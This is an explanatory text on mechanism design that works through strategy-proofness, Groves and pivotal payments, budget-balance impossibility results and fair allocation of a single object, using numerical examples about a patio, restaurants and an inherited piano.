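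The loss from this conflict is usually tiny. Börgers and Postl divided the range from 0 to 1 into 80 equally likely values and had a computer find the best rule under the Bayesian standard. This rule books Indian almost exactly when it should, except when one person's utility for Indian is below about 0.08. Its average total utility is about 0.015 per cent below the highest possible. They repeated the calculation for 100 distributions, including this one, and the loss was always below 0.025 per cent. The loss is larger if the planner cares more about one person than the other, reaching about 5 per cent at worst.

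### How much can a strategy-proof rule achieve?

Every strategy-proof rule also meets the Bayesian standard, so Börgers and Postl's impossibility theorem applies to strategy-proof rules too. But their nearly perfect rule relies on Ann not knowing Bob's value and on the planner knowing the distribution of values, so it doesn't show how well a rule can do when honesty must always be best.

Without a lottery, the planner can't respond to $t_A$ and $t_B$. For any fixed report by Bob, Ann would always make the report that gets her the restaurant she ranks highest, and the planner already knows her ranking. The same is true of Bob, so the planner must always book the same restaurant. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average total is 1 whichever restaurant the planner books.

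The planner can offer Indian and, unless both accept, toss a coin between Thai and French. The coin toss is worth ½ to each of them, so Ann should accept if $t_A$ is at least ½. If Bob refuses, her answer doesn't matter, and if he accepts, she gets whichever she prefers, Indian or the coin toss. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both. With only two outcomes, even a lottery could not make people reveal how strongly they feel, but here Ann has to weigh her second choice against a gamble on her first.

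Both people accept in a quarter of cases. When they do, each values Indian at ¾ on average, so their total value averages 1½ instead of 1. The rule therefore gains ¼ × ½ = 1/8 on average. A planner who knew both values could gain 1/6, so the rule achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

| Rule, with all values equally likely | Average gain over a coin toss | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
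| Any strategy-proof rule without chance | 0 | none |
| Indian if both accept, otherwise a coin toss | 1/8 | 75% |
| Best rule under the Bayesian standard | just under 1/6 | about 99.9% |
| Planner knows both values | 1/6 | 100% |

The missing quarter comes from cases such as $t_A = 0.9$ and $t_B = 0.4$, where Indian has a higher total than either favourite but Bob prefers the coin toss. A biased coin doesn't help. If Thai wins the toss with probability $w$, Ann accepts when $t_A$ is at least $w$ and Bob when $t_B$ is at least $1-w$. The average gain is then $w(1-w)/2$, which is highest at $w = ½$ and zero when one of them is a dictator. According to *Strategy-Proof Compromises* (Postl 2012), every strategy-proof rule that always gives the compromise a probability of either 0 or 1 is a simple threshold rule. Postl also confirms that an efficient strategy-proof rule in this setting must be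 dictatorial.

The rule depends on the planner knowing both rankings. Suppose instead that the planner has to rely on what Ann and Bob report, and offers the restaurant that neither names as a favourite. If either refuses, a coin toss decides between the two named favourites. Ann values Thai at 1, Indian at 0.9 and French at 0, while Bob values French at 1, Thai at 0.8 and Indian at 0. If both are honest, Bob refuses Indian, and Ann has an even chance of Thai. But if Ann claims that Indian is her favourite and Thai a close second, the planner offers Thai. Bob accepts because he prefers it to a coin toss between French and Indian, and Ann gets her favourite for certain.

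By Hylland's theorem, any rule that improves on a random dictatorship without knowing the rankings is open to some lie like this, as long as the planner always books a shared favourite. One response is to stop requiring dominant strategies. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) shows that a planner who knows nothing about voters' beliefs about one another can still do better than a random dictatorship. Under the paper's rules, some voters gain and none lose, but how people vote may depend on what they expect others to do.

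## Why do balanced payments fail, and how are the constraints counted?

When the landlord considered a patio that would make Bob worse off by 5, he could solve the problem by making Ann pay Bob 5, because everybody knew Bob's loss. If only Bob knows his loss, the planner can't simply pass Ann's money on to him, and the payments usually don't balance.

### Groves payments

Let $a$ be Ann's value for the patio and $b$ Bob's, after subtracting what each would contribute to the building cost. A negative value is what an agent would pay to prevent the patio. The planner should build if $a + b$ is positive, so the total value of the best decision is

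$$S(a,b) = \max(0,\ a+b).$$

Groves proposed paying each agent the other's reported value whenever the planner builds. Ann then gets $a+b$ if there is a patio and nothing if there isn't. Whatever Bob reports, she wants the patio exactly when $a+b$ is positive, and if she is honest the planner builds it in exactly those cases. The planner can also add an amount $h_A(b)$ to Ann's payment, which she can't influence because it depends only on Bob's report, and likewise an amount $h_B(a)$ to Bob's. If both are honest, Ann ends up with $S + h_A(b)$ and Bob with $S + h_B(a)$.

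Without these extra amounts the planner needs outside money. If both agents value the patio at 4, each receives 4. Clarke's version, the pivotal mechanism, sets $h_A(b) = -\max(0,b)$, which charges Ann what Bob would gain if the decision were made without her. An agent then pays only if their report changes the decision, and the payment equals the other agent's resulting loss. Suppose Ann's value is 4 and Bob's is −2. The patio is built only because of Ann's report, and it makes Bob 2 worse off, so Ann pays 2 and Bob pays nothing. The planner can't pass the 2 on to Bob, because if he received his reported loss, he would claim to lose almost 4.

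### Why no other payments work on rich domains

If Ann may have any value, only payments of Groves's kind can make the efficient decision strategy-proof. Suppose Bob has reported −2. Two reports by Ann that lead to the same decision must bring her the same payment, or she would always make the better-paid one. The planner therefore sets only one charge, the extra amount Ann pays if the patio is built. Efficiency requires building it if her value is above 2 and not building it if her value is below 2. If her value is 2.01, she must be willing to pay the charge, so it is at most 2.01. If her value is 1.99, she must be unwilling, so it is at least 1.99. Repeating this with values closer and closer to 2 shows that the charge is exactly 2, which is Bob's loss. The planner can still add an amount that depends only on Bob's report, but Groves's scheme already allows that.

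Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, when agents may have any values, every efficient strategy-proof rule uses Groves payments. Bengt Holmstrom extended this in 1979 to all smoothly connected domains, where any type can change gradually into any other without leaving the domain. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) uses a similar description for all strategy-proof rules with two outcomes, efficient or not. The other agents' reports set a threshold for each agent, and an agent who can change the outcome must face a charge equal to it.

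### The test for balance

Payments balance if Ann and Bob together end up with exactly $S$. Under Groves payments they end up with $2S + h_A(b) + h_B(a)$, so balance requires

$$S(a,b) = -h_A(b) - h_B(a)$$

at every profile. The total value of the best decision would have to split into a part that depends only on Ann's value and a part that depends only on Bob's. Raising Ann's value from $a$ to $a'$ would then add the same amount to $S$ whatever Bob's value was. For every pair of values for each agent, we would have

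$$S(a',b') - S(a,b') - S(a',b) + S(a,b) = 0.$$

The left side is called a mixed difference. Suppose Ann's and Bob's values can each be −2 or 4. Raising Ann's value from −2 to 4 increases $S$ from 2 to 8 if Bob's value is 4, and from 0 to 2 if Bob's value is −2. The mixed difference is 6 − 2 = 4, so no choice of $h_A$ and $h_B$ balances the budget.

Ann's value adds to $S$ only when the planner builds, and the planner builds more often when Bob's value is higher, so the mixed difference is positive whenever the planner builds at the two high values but not at the two low ones. With two agents who each have at least two possible values, Groves payments can therefore balance only if the planner makes the same decision at the lowest and highest profiles. The landlord did not have this problem when everybody knew that Bob's loss was 5, because Bob then had only one possible value.

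With $n$ agents, each agent's payoff is $S$ plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Balance then requires

$$(n-1)\,S(v) = -\sum_i h_i(v_{-i}),$$

where $v$ lists all the values and $v_{-i}$ leaves out agent $i$'s. Pick a low and a high value for each agent, which gives $2^n$ profiles. Add up $S$ over these profiles, with a plus sign if an even number of agents have the low value and a minus sign otherwise. Each amount $h_i$ appears twice with opposite signs, once for each of agent $i$'s two values, so the right side cancels and the sum for $S$ must be zero too.

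Yi, Wang and Li (2018), in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*, use this identity, which they credit to Mark Walker and to Danilov and Sotskov, to show how large the waste can get. Their construction has two agents who each value the project at either $r$ or $-2r$, so the planner builds only if both values are $r$. Then $S$ is $2r$ at that profile and zero at the other three, so the mixed difference is $2r$. If the planner has no outside money, the agents must lose at least $2r$ in total over the two profiles where they disagree. They get no patio at either profile, yet they lose at least $r$ at one of them. Since $r$ can be any positive number, the planner can't guarantee a limit on waste that depends only on what the agents gain from the chosen outcome.

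Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, found that in a broad class of problems that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover, a strategy-proof rule misses the optimum almost everywhere. The failure is less widespread for a build-or-not decision, because the pivotal mechanism wastes no money when both agents want the patio.

### A case that passes

The test is easier to pass when the planner can adjust the outcome finely and there are more than two agents. Suppose the planner chooses the size $K$ of the patio, and an agent with type $\theta$ values it at $\theta K - K^2/2$. The best size is the average of the agents' types, which gives

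$$S = \frac{(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_n)^2}{2n}.$$

With three agents, multiplying out the square gives terms such as $\theta_1^2/6$ and $\theta_1\theta_2/3$. Each term leaves out at least one agent, so the planner can put it into that agent's $h$, and the budget balances. With two agents, the term $\theta_1\theta_2/2$ involves both, so the planner can't put it into either agent's $h$.

Groves and Martin Loeb discovered this case in 1975. In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (1980), Laffont and Maskin replaced differences with derivatives and found a necessary and sufficient condition for balance when types and outcomes vary smoothly. They showed that payments between two agents can never balance if each agent can always change the size slightly by changing their report. With three or more agents, payments can balance for the quadratic values above but not, for example,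 for $K - \theta K^2$. They conjectured that the quadratic case was the only nontrivial one. Other kinds of problems have further exceptions. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) mentions a sequencing problem that Suijs studied in 1996 and finds others among auctions of several objects.

### How many conditions are there?

If each of $n$ agents has $k$ types, there are $k^n$ profiles and so $k^n$ balance equations. The planner can choose $n k^{n-1}$ amounts $h_i$, one for each agent and each combination of the others' types. Comparing these two numbers is misleading, because different choices of the amounts can have the same effect on the equations. With two agents, for example, adding 1 to every $h_A$ and subtracting 1 from every $h_B$ leaves the sum $h_A + h_B$ unchanged in every equation.

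Balance imposes $(k-1)^n$ independent conditions on $S$. To count them, we choose one type of each agent as a baseline. For each profile in which nobody has the baseline type, the mixed difference that compares each agent's type with the baseline must be zero. These conditions are independent because each contains the value of $S$ at its own profile, which appears in none of the others. All other mixed differences are combinations of these. The conditions are also sufficient. If they hold, the value of $S$ at any profile without baseline types is a sum of values of $S$ at profiles where somebody has the baseline type. The planner can put each of those values into the $h$ of a person whose type is fixed at the baseline.

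| Agents | Types each | Balance equations | Amounts to choose | Independent conditions on $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 27 | 8 |

In the last row there are as many amounts as equations, and eight conditions still remain.

For the patio, suppose each agent's value may be −2, 1 or 4. The totals $S$ are:

| | Bob −2 | Bob 1 | Bob 4 |
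|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann −2** | 0 (no patio) | 0 (no patio) | 2 |
| **Ann 1** | 0 (no patio) | 2 | 5 |
| **Ann 4** | 2 | 5 | 8 |

With −2 as the baseline, the mixed difference is 2 when both people have value 1, 3 in the two cases where one has 1 and the other has 4, and 4 when both have 4. Payments can balance only if all four are zero.

### Gaps between values leave room

These conditions apply to Groves payments, but when people have only a few possible values, other payments may work too. If Bob reports −2, the planner builds only if Ann reports 4. Ann's charge must be at least 1, so that she doesn't claim 4 when her value is 1, and at most 4, so that she doesn't understate her value when it is 4. Groves's charge of 2 is only one possibility, because Ann can't have a value between 1 and 4. If she could have any value in that interval, the charge would have to be 2 to satisfy the same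 two conditions.

If no agent can value the patio at 1, the charge can be anything from −2 to 4, including zero. The planner can then build if anyone wants the patio and use no payments. This is efficient, since the patio is worth 2 in total even when one agent values it at 4 and the other at −2. Honesty is a dominant strategy because the rule is a vote between two outcomes. Yet the mixed difference is still 4, so no Groves payments balance. A nonzero mixed difference therefore proves an impossibility only if the domain is rich enough to force Groves payments.

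Laffont and Maskin credit a referee with pointing out that shrinking a domain can allow efficient strategy-proof rules outside Groves's scheme. A smaller domain has fewer incentive constraints, and a removed constraint may have been what ruled out some other payment. Hagen (2019), in *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions*, found that whether a fair and collusion-proof rule exists for one object can depend on whether the possible values form a finite set or an interval, a choice economists often make for convenience. A planner who wants to raise money can also use the gaps between possible values, by charging 4 instead of 2. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the most profitable efficient rules for disconnected type spaces, using a generalisation of Groves payments.

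### Ten constraints that contradict each other

With the value 1 back, no payments work. Write $r_A(a,b)$ for the amount that Ann receives when she reports $a$ and Bob reports $b$. It is negative if she pays. The planner must choose 18 payments subject to 9 balance equations and 36 incentive constraints. We need only three of the constraints on Ann:

| Bob's report | Ann's lie | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
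| 4 | value 4, claims −2 | $r_A(4,4) \ge r_A(-2,4)$ |
| −2 | value 1, claims 4 | $r_A(1,-2) \ge 1 + r_A(4,-2)$ |
| −2 | value −2, claims 1 | $r_A(-2,-2) \ge r_A(1,-2)$ |

In the first row, the planner builds whatever Ann reports, so only the payments matter. In the second, honesty means no patio, while the lie gets her one worth 1. In the third, there is no patio either way. Adding the three constraints cancels $r_A(1,-2)$ and leaves

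$$r_A(4,4) - r_A(-2,4) - r_A(4,-2) + r_A(-2,-2) \ \ge\ 1.$$

The same three constraints for Bob give the same inequality for his payments. When we add the two inequalities, the left side is the sum of the total payments at four profiles, with alternating signs. Balance makes each total zero, so the inequality would require 0 to be at least 2, which is impossible.

This impossibility proof uses four balance equations and six incentive constraints. The balance equations involve only the values −2 and 4, but the value 1 is also needed because an agent with that value has an incentive to report 4. Without the value 1, each agent's left side has to be at least −2 instead of 1, and there is no contradiction.

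Ann's left side equals the charge she faces for getting the patio when Bob opposes it, and Bob's equals the charge he faces for getting it when Ann opposes it. These are equalities because honesty rules out paying an agent differently for reports that don't change the decision. Balance then requires the two charges to add up to zero, but if both agents may have the value 1, both charges must be at least 1.

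It matters that both agents can have the value 1. If Ann's value can be −2, 1 or 4 but Bob's only −2 or 4, the planner can build whenever the total is positive and have Ann pay Bob 1 each time. When Bob reports −2, Ann gets the patio only by reporting 4, and at a price of 1 she gains from doing so only if her value is 4. When Bob reports 4, she gets the patio and pays 1 whatever she reports. The payment of 1 is too small to make Bob want a patio he values at −2. But if Bob could also have the value 1, he would then claim 4 when Ann's value is −2, and the planner would build even though the total value is −1.

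### Losing money or deciding badly

Suppose all nine profiles are equally likely. If the planner knew the values, $S$ would sum to 24 over the nine profiles. The pivotal mechanism makes the same decisions, but money leaves the group at four profiles. When one agent has 4 and the other −2, the agent who wants the patio pays 2. When one has 1 and the other −2, the agent who opposes the patio pays 1 for preventing it. Each case occurs at two profiles, so the losses sum to 6, which leaves 18.

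No other Groves payments do better here without outside money. There are six amounts $h$, and each appears exactly once across the three profiles where Ann and Bob have equal values. To avoid a deficit at those profiles, the six amounts must total at least 0 + 2 + 8 = 10. Each amount appears three times over all nine profiles, so the planner takes back at least 30, 6 more than the 24 that would balance the budget.

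Because there are gaps between the values, a rule can lose less money. The planner makes the efficient decisions and charges 1 to an agent with value 4 who overrides a −2, and nothing otherwise. This loses 2 in total and leaves 22. The certificate shows that no efficient strategy-proof rule can lose less without outside money, because adding up the same constraints gives a loss of at least 2 over the two profiles where the values are 4 and −2.

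A vote in which anyone can insist on the patio also reaches a total of 22. It wrongly builds the patio at the two profiles where one agent values it at 1 and the other at −2, and each mistake lowers the total by only 1. The total is 20 if both must agree and 21 if Ann decides alone.

| Strategy-proof rule | Value from decisions | Money lost | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | 24 | 6 | 18 |
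| Efficient decisions, cheapest charges | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| Anyone can insist | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Anyone can insist, and Ann pays Bob 1 if there is a patio | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last rule is a vote on a package of a patio and a fixed payment. If Ann values the patio at 1, the payment makes her indifferent to the package, and she leaves the decision to Bob. The only remaining mistake occurs when Ann values the patio at −2 and Bob values it at 1. No strategy-proof rule without chance or outside money can beat 23, because always deciding efficiently loses at least 2 in money and any wrong decision loses at least 1 in value. The rule favours Bob, but the planner can toss a coin beforehand to decide who pays whom. Athanasiou and Valletta study votes with fixed payments like this one where everyone must agree to the package.

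Voting does well even though it ignores how much people care. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner compare it with the pivotal mechanism for two agents whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3. If the values were known, the average total payoff would be 1. The pivotal mechanism achieves ½, and a vote achieves ¾, whether the patio needs one supporter or two.

They also prove a result for any number of agents. Among strategy-proof rules that need no outside money, treat agents alike in making the decision, and give nobody a reason to abstain, the best is a vote with a suitable threshold and no payments. This holds if the distribution of values has increasing hazard rates, as the uniform distribution does.

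The proof relies on the fact that these rules can't return any of the money they collect. Whatever the others report, Ann can choose a report that leaves nobody pivotal. If the planner would build anyway, for instance, she can copy the strongest supporter's report. The planner then collects nothing. But the amount returned to Ann can't depend on her report, so the planner would still owe it to her and have no money to pay it. Any rule that responds to strength of feeling therefore loses money, and under increasing hazard rates this loss outweighs the gain from better decisions.

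The result depends on the distribution. When hazard rates are decreasing, so that very strong feelings are relatively common, the pivotal mechanism is best. It is also best in large groups if the planner doesn't know whether supporters or opponents feel more strongly and the number of votes doesn't indicate which.

Treating agents alike can also lower the total. With four agents whose values lie between −3 and 3, the best vote gives an average total of 36/32. The planner can get 39/32 by ignoring one person's value, making the best decision for the other three, and giving the ignored person all the money the three pay. The money stays in the group, and the person who gets it can't affect the amount. Nath and Sandholm call such a person a sink agent, and they show that the loss from ignoring one agent shrinks as the group grows. Their theorem that balanced strategy-proof rules need a sink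 can't extend to every problem with two outcomes, because a vote is balanced and counts everyone.

Other researchers keep the efficient decision and try to return as much money as possible. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for Groves payments that cost the agents as little as possible without a deficit. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) studies three or more agents deciding on a project that costs 1 and is worth between 0 and 1 to each agent. The aim is to choose amounts $h$ that come as close as possible to satisfying the balance equation at every profile.

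### Paying for the expected effect

The conflict disappears if honesty only has to be best on average. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published the solution in 1979, and Drexl and Kleiner also credit Arrow. Groves paid Ann the value Bob actually gets from the decision, while the new rule pays her the value Bob can be expected to get, given her report. This works because, under the Bayesian standard, agents care only about their average payoff, according to review notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

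If Bob's values −2, 1 and 4 are equally likely, Ann's payment is easy to work out:

- If she reports −2, the planner builds only when Bob has 4, so his average value from the decision is 4/3.
- If she reports 1, the planner builds when he has 1 or 4, which gives (1 + 4)/3 = 5/3.
- If she reports 4, the planner always builds, which gives (−2 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1.

Bob pays Ann this amount, and Ann pays Bob the corresponding amount for his report, so the payments add up to zero at every profile. What Ann pays depends only on Bob's report, so it doesn't affect her incentives. Apart from what she pays, her average payoff equals the average total value, which is highest when she reports honestly. For example, if her value is 1 and she reports it honestly, she gets on average 2/3 from the patio and 5/3 from Bob, or 7/3 in total. If she claims 4, she gets 1 + 1 = 2, and if she claims −2, she gets 1/3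 + 4/3 = 5/3. The agents keep the full 24, which is 1 more than the best strategy-proof rule without chance achieves.

The rule must break some of the ten constraints in the certificate. It satisfies the four balance equations and breaks all six incentive constraints, each by 1/3, which accounts for the whole gap of 2. For example, suppose Ann's value is 1 and she knows that Bob will report −2. Before she pays Bob, she gets 5/3 by reporting honestly. If she claims 4 instead, she gets a patio worth 1 and a payment of 1, for a total of 2, which is 1/3 more.

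She doesn't need exactly the right beliefs, though. Suppose she thinks Bob has −2 with probability $q$, and otherwise is equally likely to have 1 or 4. Honesty is then best for her, whatever her value, as long as $q$ is between 1/6 and 2/3. The gaps between the values help here as well, because with a continuous range of values, even a small error in beliefs could make some small lie worthwhile.

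The calculation also assumes that Ann can't infer anything about Bob's value from her own. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) generalises the rule to groups whose values all depend on a common shock. The budget can still balance, but it can't if honesty has to be best whatever agents believe about one another. Somebody who dislikes the patio can also expect to lose. If Ann's value is −2, her average payoff is −2/3, which matters if she is free to refuse.

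*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) proposes keeping the efficient decision and replacing the Groves payments with several balanced payment rules, without telling the agents which one will apply. In one example, the winner of an auction would normally pay 6 to the planner. Every possible rule instead keeps the money among the bidders, and in one version no bidder ever pays more than before. The approach needs agents who don't treat this uncertainty like an ordinary lottery. If Ann and Bob both gave the payment rules the same probabilities, their average payments would balance at every profile. Those averages would then have to satisfy the same ten constraints, which again require 0 to be at least 2.

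## How many possible valuations does the impossibility need?

In the patio example, an efficient, strategy-proof and balanced rule exists when the possible values are −2 and 4, but not when 1 is added. When two people compete for one object, the impossibility needs four possible values instead of three. Suppose Ann and Bob inherit a piano that only one of them can have. One may pay the other, but no money may come from or go to anyone else. Efficiency requires the piano to go to whoever values it more, and if they value it equally, either may get it. A strategy-proof rule can meet these requirements if each person's possible values are $100, $200 and $300, but not if $400 is also possible.

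### Three values and four values

The payments can depend only on who gets the piano. If Ann gets it at some profile and we raise her report to the highest possible value, she still gets it. Her payment can't change, because she would then gain by misreporting at one of the two values. If we then lower Bob's report to the lowest possible value, Ann still gets the piano, so Bob's payment can't change for the same reason, and since the payments balance, neither can hers. Every profile where Ann gets the piano leads to this same pair of reports, so she pays the same amount at all of them. The same argument applies to Bob.

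Let Ann pay Bob $p$ when she gets the piano, and let Bob pay Ann $q$ when he does. Getting the piano costs Ann $g = p + q$, because she pays $p$ and also misses out on $q$. It costs Bob the same amount. Two ties limit this gap between the loser's and the winner's payment:

- **Both report the lowest value.** One of them, say Bob, doesn't get the piano. If he had the second-lowest value, efficiency would give it to him, and he must not prefer to lose it by claiming the lowest. So $g$ is at most the second-lowest value.
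- **Both report the highest value.** One of them, say Ann, gets the piano. If she had the second-highest value, Bob would get it, and she must not prefer to win it by claiming the highest. So $g$ is at least the second-highest value.

With four values, $g$ would have to be at most $200 and at least $300. With three, both limits are $200, so $g$ must be $200. For example, whoever gets the piano can pay the other $100. An agent with value $300 then wants the piano, an agent with value $100 doesn't, and an agent with value $200 is indifferent. The only agents who would rather swap are the loser when both have value $300 and the winner when both have value $100, and neither can bring that about by lying. With two values, any $g$ between them works.

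The argument doesn't depend on how far apart the values are. They can differ by a cent, or be negative if the object is a chore that one of the two agents must do. Ohseto (2000), in *Design of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, derives the same limits and shows that they describe all the efficient strategy-proof rules for two agents with two or three values. Schummer (2000), in *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation*, finds a similar conflict when the planner assigns people to positions and compensates them with money.

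### Larger groups

With three or more agents, the planner can divide the winner's payment unequally among the losers, and can vary the division with the reports. The payments then no longer have to depend only on who gets the piano, so the proof for two people fails. Ohseto found another proof for $n$ agents whose values can be any whole number from $a$ to $b$. No strategy-proof rule is efficient and balanced if

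$$b - a > \frac{2^n + 2n^2 - 2n - 2}{n-1}.$$

The proof gives agent $i$ a low value $a+i$ and a high value $b-i$, so that no two agents ever tie. This makes $2^n$ profiles. Ohseto adds up the balance equations for the profiles where an even number of agents report their high values and subtracts those for the profiles where an odd number do. The incentive constraints then make all the payments cancel.

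Under Groves payments, an agent who takes the piano from someone else pays exactly that person's value. With whole-number values, the constraints fix this charge only to within 1. The sum contains $2^n - 2$ such charges, so the slack is at most $2^n - 2$. With exact Groves charges, the budget would be off by $(n-1)(b-a-2n)$. If this is more than the slack, no payments can balance the budget, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula.

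For two people, the formula requires eight consecutive whole numbers, but four values are enough. Allowing ties gives a sharper count. With Cat added, there are three heirs, and the possible values are $100, $200, $300 and $400. There are eight profiles in which everyone reports either $100 or $400. An heir's charge is how much money the heir loses by reporting $400 instead of $100 while the others' reports stay the same.

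If the switch doesn't affect whether the agent gets the piano, the charge is zero. If it does and somebody else reports $400, the charge is between $300 and $400, since an agent with value $300 would claim $400 if the charge were below $300. If both others report $100, the charge is at most $200, since an agent with value $200 must be willing to pay it. One person gets the piano even when all three report $100, so that person's charge is zero when the others report $100.

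We add the total payments at the profiles where one or three people report $400 and subtract those where none or two do. Balance makes every total zero, and the result simplifies to an equation in which the charge when all three report $400, plus two charges from profiles where only one person does, equals the three charges from profiles where two people do. The first sum is at most 400 + 200 + 200 = 800, and the second is at least 3 × 300 = 900, so no rule works.

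The same count works for $n$ agents and any four values $x_1 < x_2 < x_3 < x_4$ with

$$(n-1)(x_3 - x_2) > (2^{n-1} - n)(x_4 - x_3).$$

For two agents the right side is zero, so any four values work. For ten agents, the gap between the middle two values must be about 56 times the gap between the top two.

Ohseto also proved that, for any spacing of the values and any number of agents, no efficient strategy-proof rule exists on four or more values if everyone who doesn't get the object must receive the same amount of money. The limits on $g$ from the two-person proof apply again. With three values, such a rule exists for any number of agents: the winner pays each of the others $1/n$ of the middle value. So with four or more values, an efficient strategy-proof rule must sometimes leave someone envying another person's combination of piano and money, because an envy-free allocation is always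 efficient and pays all the losers the same amount.

The table shows how many consecutive whole-number values are enough for each impossibility. The last column replaces efficiency with a requirement of fairness.

| Agents | Ohseto's formula | Sharper count | Losers paid equally | Equal treatment instead of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
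| 10 | 135 | 59 | 4 | 11 |

### Equal treatment instead of efficiency

The three-value rule for Ann and Bob is efficient but not always fair. If both value the piano at $300, the winner's payoff is $200 and the loser's is $100. A planner might prefer a rule that always leaves two people with the same value equally well off, even if it sometimes gives the piano to the person who values it less.

*Essays in Mechanism Design* (Tamura, 2016) presents a theorem by Tamura, Miki Kato and Shinji Ohseto. If $n$ agents have at least $n+1$ possible values in common and one of them must get the object, no balanced strategy-proof rule treats equals equally. Three values are therefore enough for Ann and Bob, and the proof is short. If both report $300, equal treatment requires the winner to pay the other $150, so that each gains $150. If the loser reports $100 instead, the loser still doesn't get the piano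 and must still receive $150, so the winner pays $150 when reporting $300 against $100. By the same argument, the winner of a tie at $200 pays $100 when reporting $200 against $100, and the winner of a tie at $100 pays $50.

There are three ties and two people, so one person must win two of them. Suppose Ann wins at $300 and at $200. When Bob reports $100, she gets the piano for $150 if she reports $300 and for $100 if she reports $200, so she lies when her value is $300. With more people, the proof also starts from a tie. People who don't have the object lower their reports to the lowest value one at a time, until only one person still reports the original value. The hard part, which uses equal treatment repeatedly, is showing that nobody who has lowered their report gets the object and that its price doesn't change. The object may pass between people who haven't yet lowered their reports,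 but the last of them ends up with it. Repeating this for each of the $n$ higher values and adding the tie at the lowest value gives $n+1$ cases. With only $n$ people, somebody gets the object in two of them. Everyone else reports the lowest value in both, so this person can choose between two prices.

When there are only as many values as people, each person can win a different tie. Ando, Kato and Ohseto (2008), in *Strategy-proof and symmetric allocation of an indivisible good*, found rules on such a domain that Tamura calls sequential mechanisms. A simple example for Ann, Bob and Cat uses the values $300, $600 and $900:

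1. Ann gets the piano if she reports $900, and pays the others $300 each.
2. Otherwise Bob gets it if he reports $600 or $900, and pays the others $200 each.
3. Otherwise Cat gets it and pays the others $100 each.

Nobody gains by lying. If Ann's value is $600, for instance, buying the piano would gain her nothing, while declining it brings her at least $100. When all three value the piano equally, each ends up with a third of that value.

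But this is weaker than equal treatment. If Ann's value is $300 and Bob's and Cat's are both $900, Bob ends up with $500 and Cat with $200. Tamura notes that the 2008 rules also guarantee equality only when everybody has the same value, and leaves open whether full equal treatment is possible with $n$ or fewer values. For two people the two requirements are the same. If the possible values are $100 and $300, one efficient rule that meets them is to sell Bob the piano for $150 if he reports $300 and otherwise sell it to Ann for $50, with the money going to the other person.

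The planner could also toss a coin to decide who gets the piano for free. This treats Ann and Bob alike before the toss, however many values are possible, but one of them ends up with a piano and the other with nothing. Tamura's theorem concerns rules that don't use chance, under which people with the same valuation must end up equally well off.

Giving up both efficiency and equal treatment still leaves little choice. Ohseto studied balanced strategy-proof rules for people who may have any positive value. These rules satisfy participation, pay all losers the same amount, and let the winner keep the object if only the winner's value rises. Under such a rule, at most two particular people can ever get the object. One of them, say Ann, gets it for free unless the other, Bob, buys it at a fixed price. Depending on the rule, Bob alone decides whether to buy, or Ann must also prefer the sale.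 Everyone else's report is ignored, but they each receive a share of the price.

### Keeping the object from everyone

The planner could also never give the piano to anyone. Without payments, this rule is strategy-proof, balanced and perfectly equal, but useless. Zhao (2024), in *Strategy-proof and anonymous allocation mechanisms in economies with an indivisible good*, therefore requires only that somebody get the object at one or more profiles. With two or three agents who may have any positive value, no balanced strategy-proof rule that treats the agents alike meets even this requirement.

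By Tamura's theorem, the planner must withhold the object at some profile. Zhao shows that the planner must then also withhold it at some profile where everyone has the same value $x$, and whenever all values are below $x$. Since somebody gets the object at some profile, such values of $x$ have an upper limit. When all values are above this limit, somebody always gets the object. But infinitely many values lie above the limit, so this contradicts Tamura's theorem. Zhao doesn't know whether the result holds for four or more agents.

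Gaps between the possible values can again avoid the impossibility. Suppose Ann and Bob can value the piano at $100, $200, $300 or $1,000. The planner withholds it unless somebody reports $1,000, in which case that person gets it and pays the other $500. Both then gain $500, and nobody with a lower value wants to buy at $500. This is a balanced version of a rule by Hagen, who showed that withholding the object can make a rule both fair and immune to lies by groups if there is a highest possible value with a gap below it. In Hagen's rule, the price can be anywhere in that gap, and the planner may gain or lose money. To balance the payments for two people, the price must be half the highest value, so that value must be more than twice the next one. The rule is also very wasteful, because nobody gets the piano when both value it at $300.

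### Are there ever so few values?

Ohseto considers domains of two or three values "very unrealistic" and concludes that the impossibility can't be avoided. This is reasonable for a piano, which somebody could value at almost any amount. Even if we count money only in cents, as Tamura suggests, there are 100,001 possible values from $0 to $1,000, enough for Ohseto's formula to cover groups of up to 20 people. Narrowing the range doesn't avoid the impossibility either, because Nath and Sandholm's theorem that a balanced strategy-proof rule must ignore somebody's values requires only a bounded open interval of values.

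Sometimes, though, a price list determines what an object is worth. Suppose Ann and Bob's employer has one free parking permit, and the garage otherwise charges $100, $200 or $300 a month depending on the size of the car. If both will park there anyway and care only about the fee, the permit is worth one of those three amounts to each of them. The employer can give it to whoever has the larger car and have that person pay the other person $100 a month. If the garage introduces a fourth price, no efficient, balanced and strategy-proof rule exists.

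The three-value rule also fails if $g$ differs even slightly from the middle value. If the permit saves Ann $200 but she also dislikes queuing at the ticket machine, it may be worth $201 to her. She then does best to claim that she has a large car, and if ties go to her, she gets the permit even when it is worth $300 to Bob.

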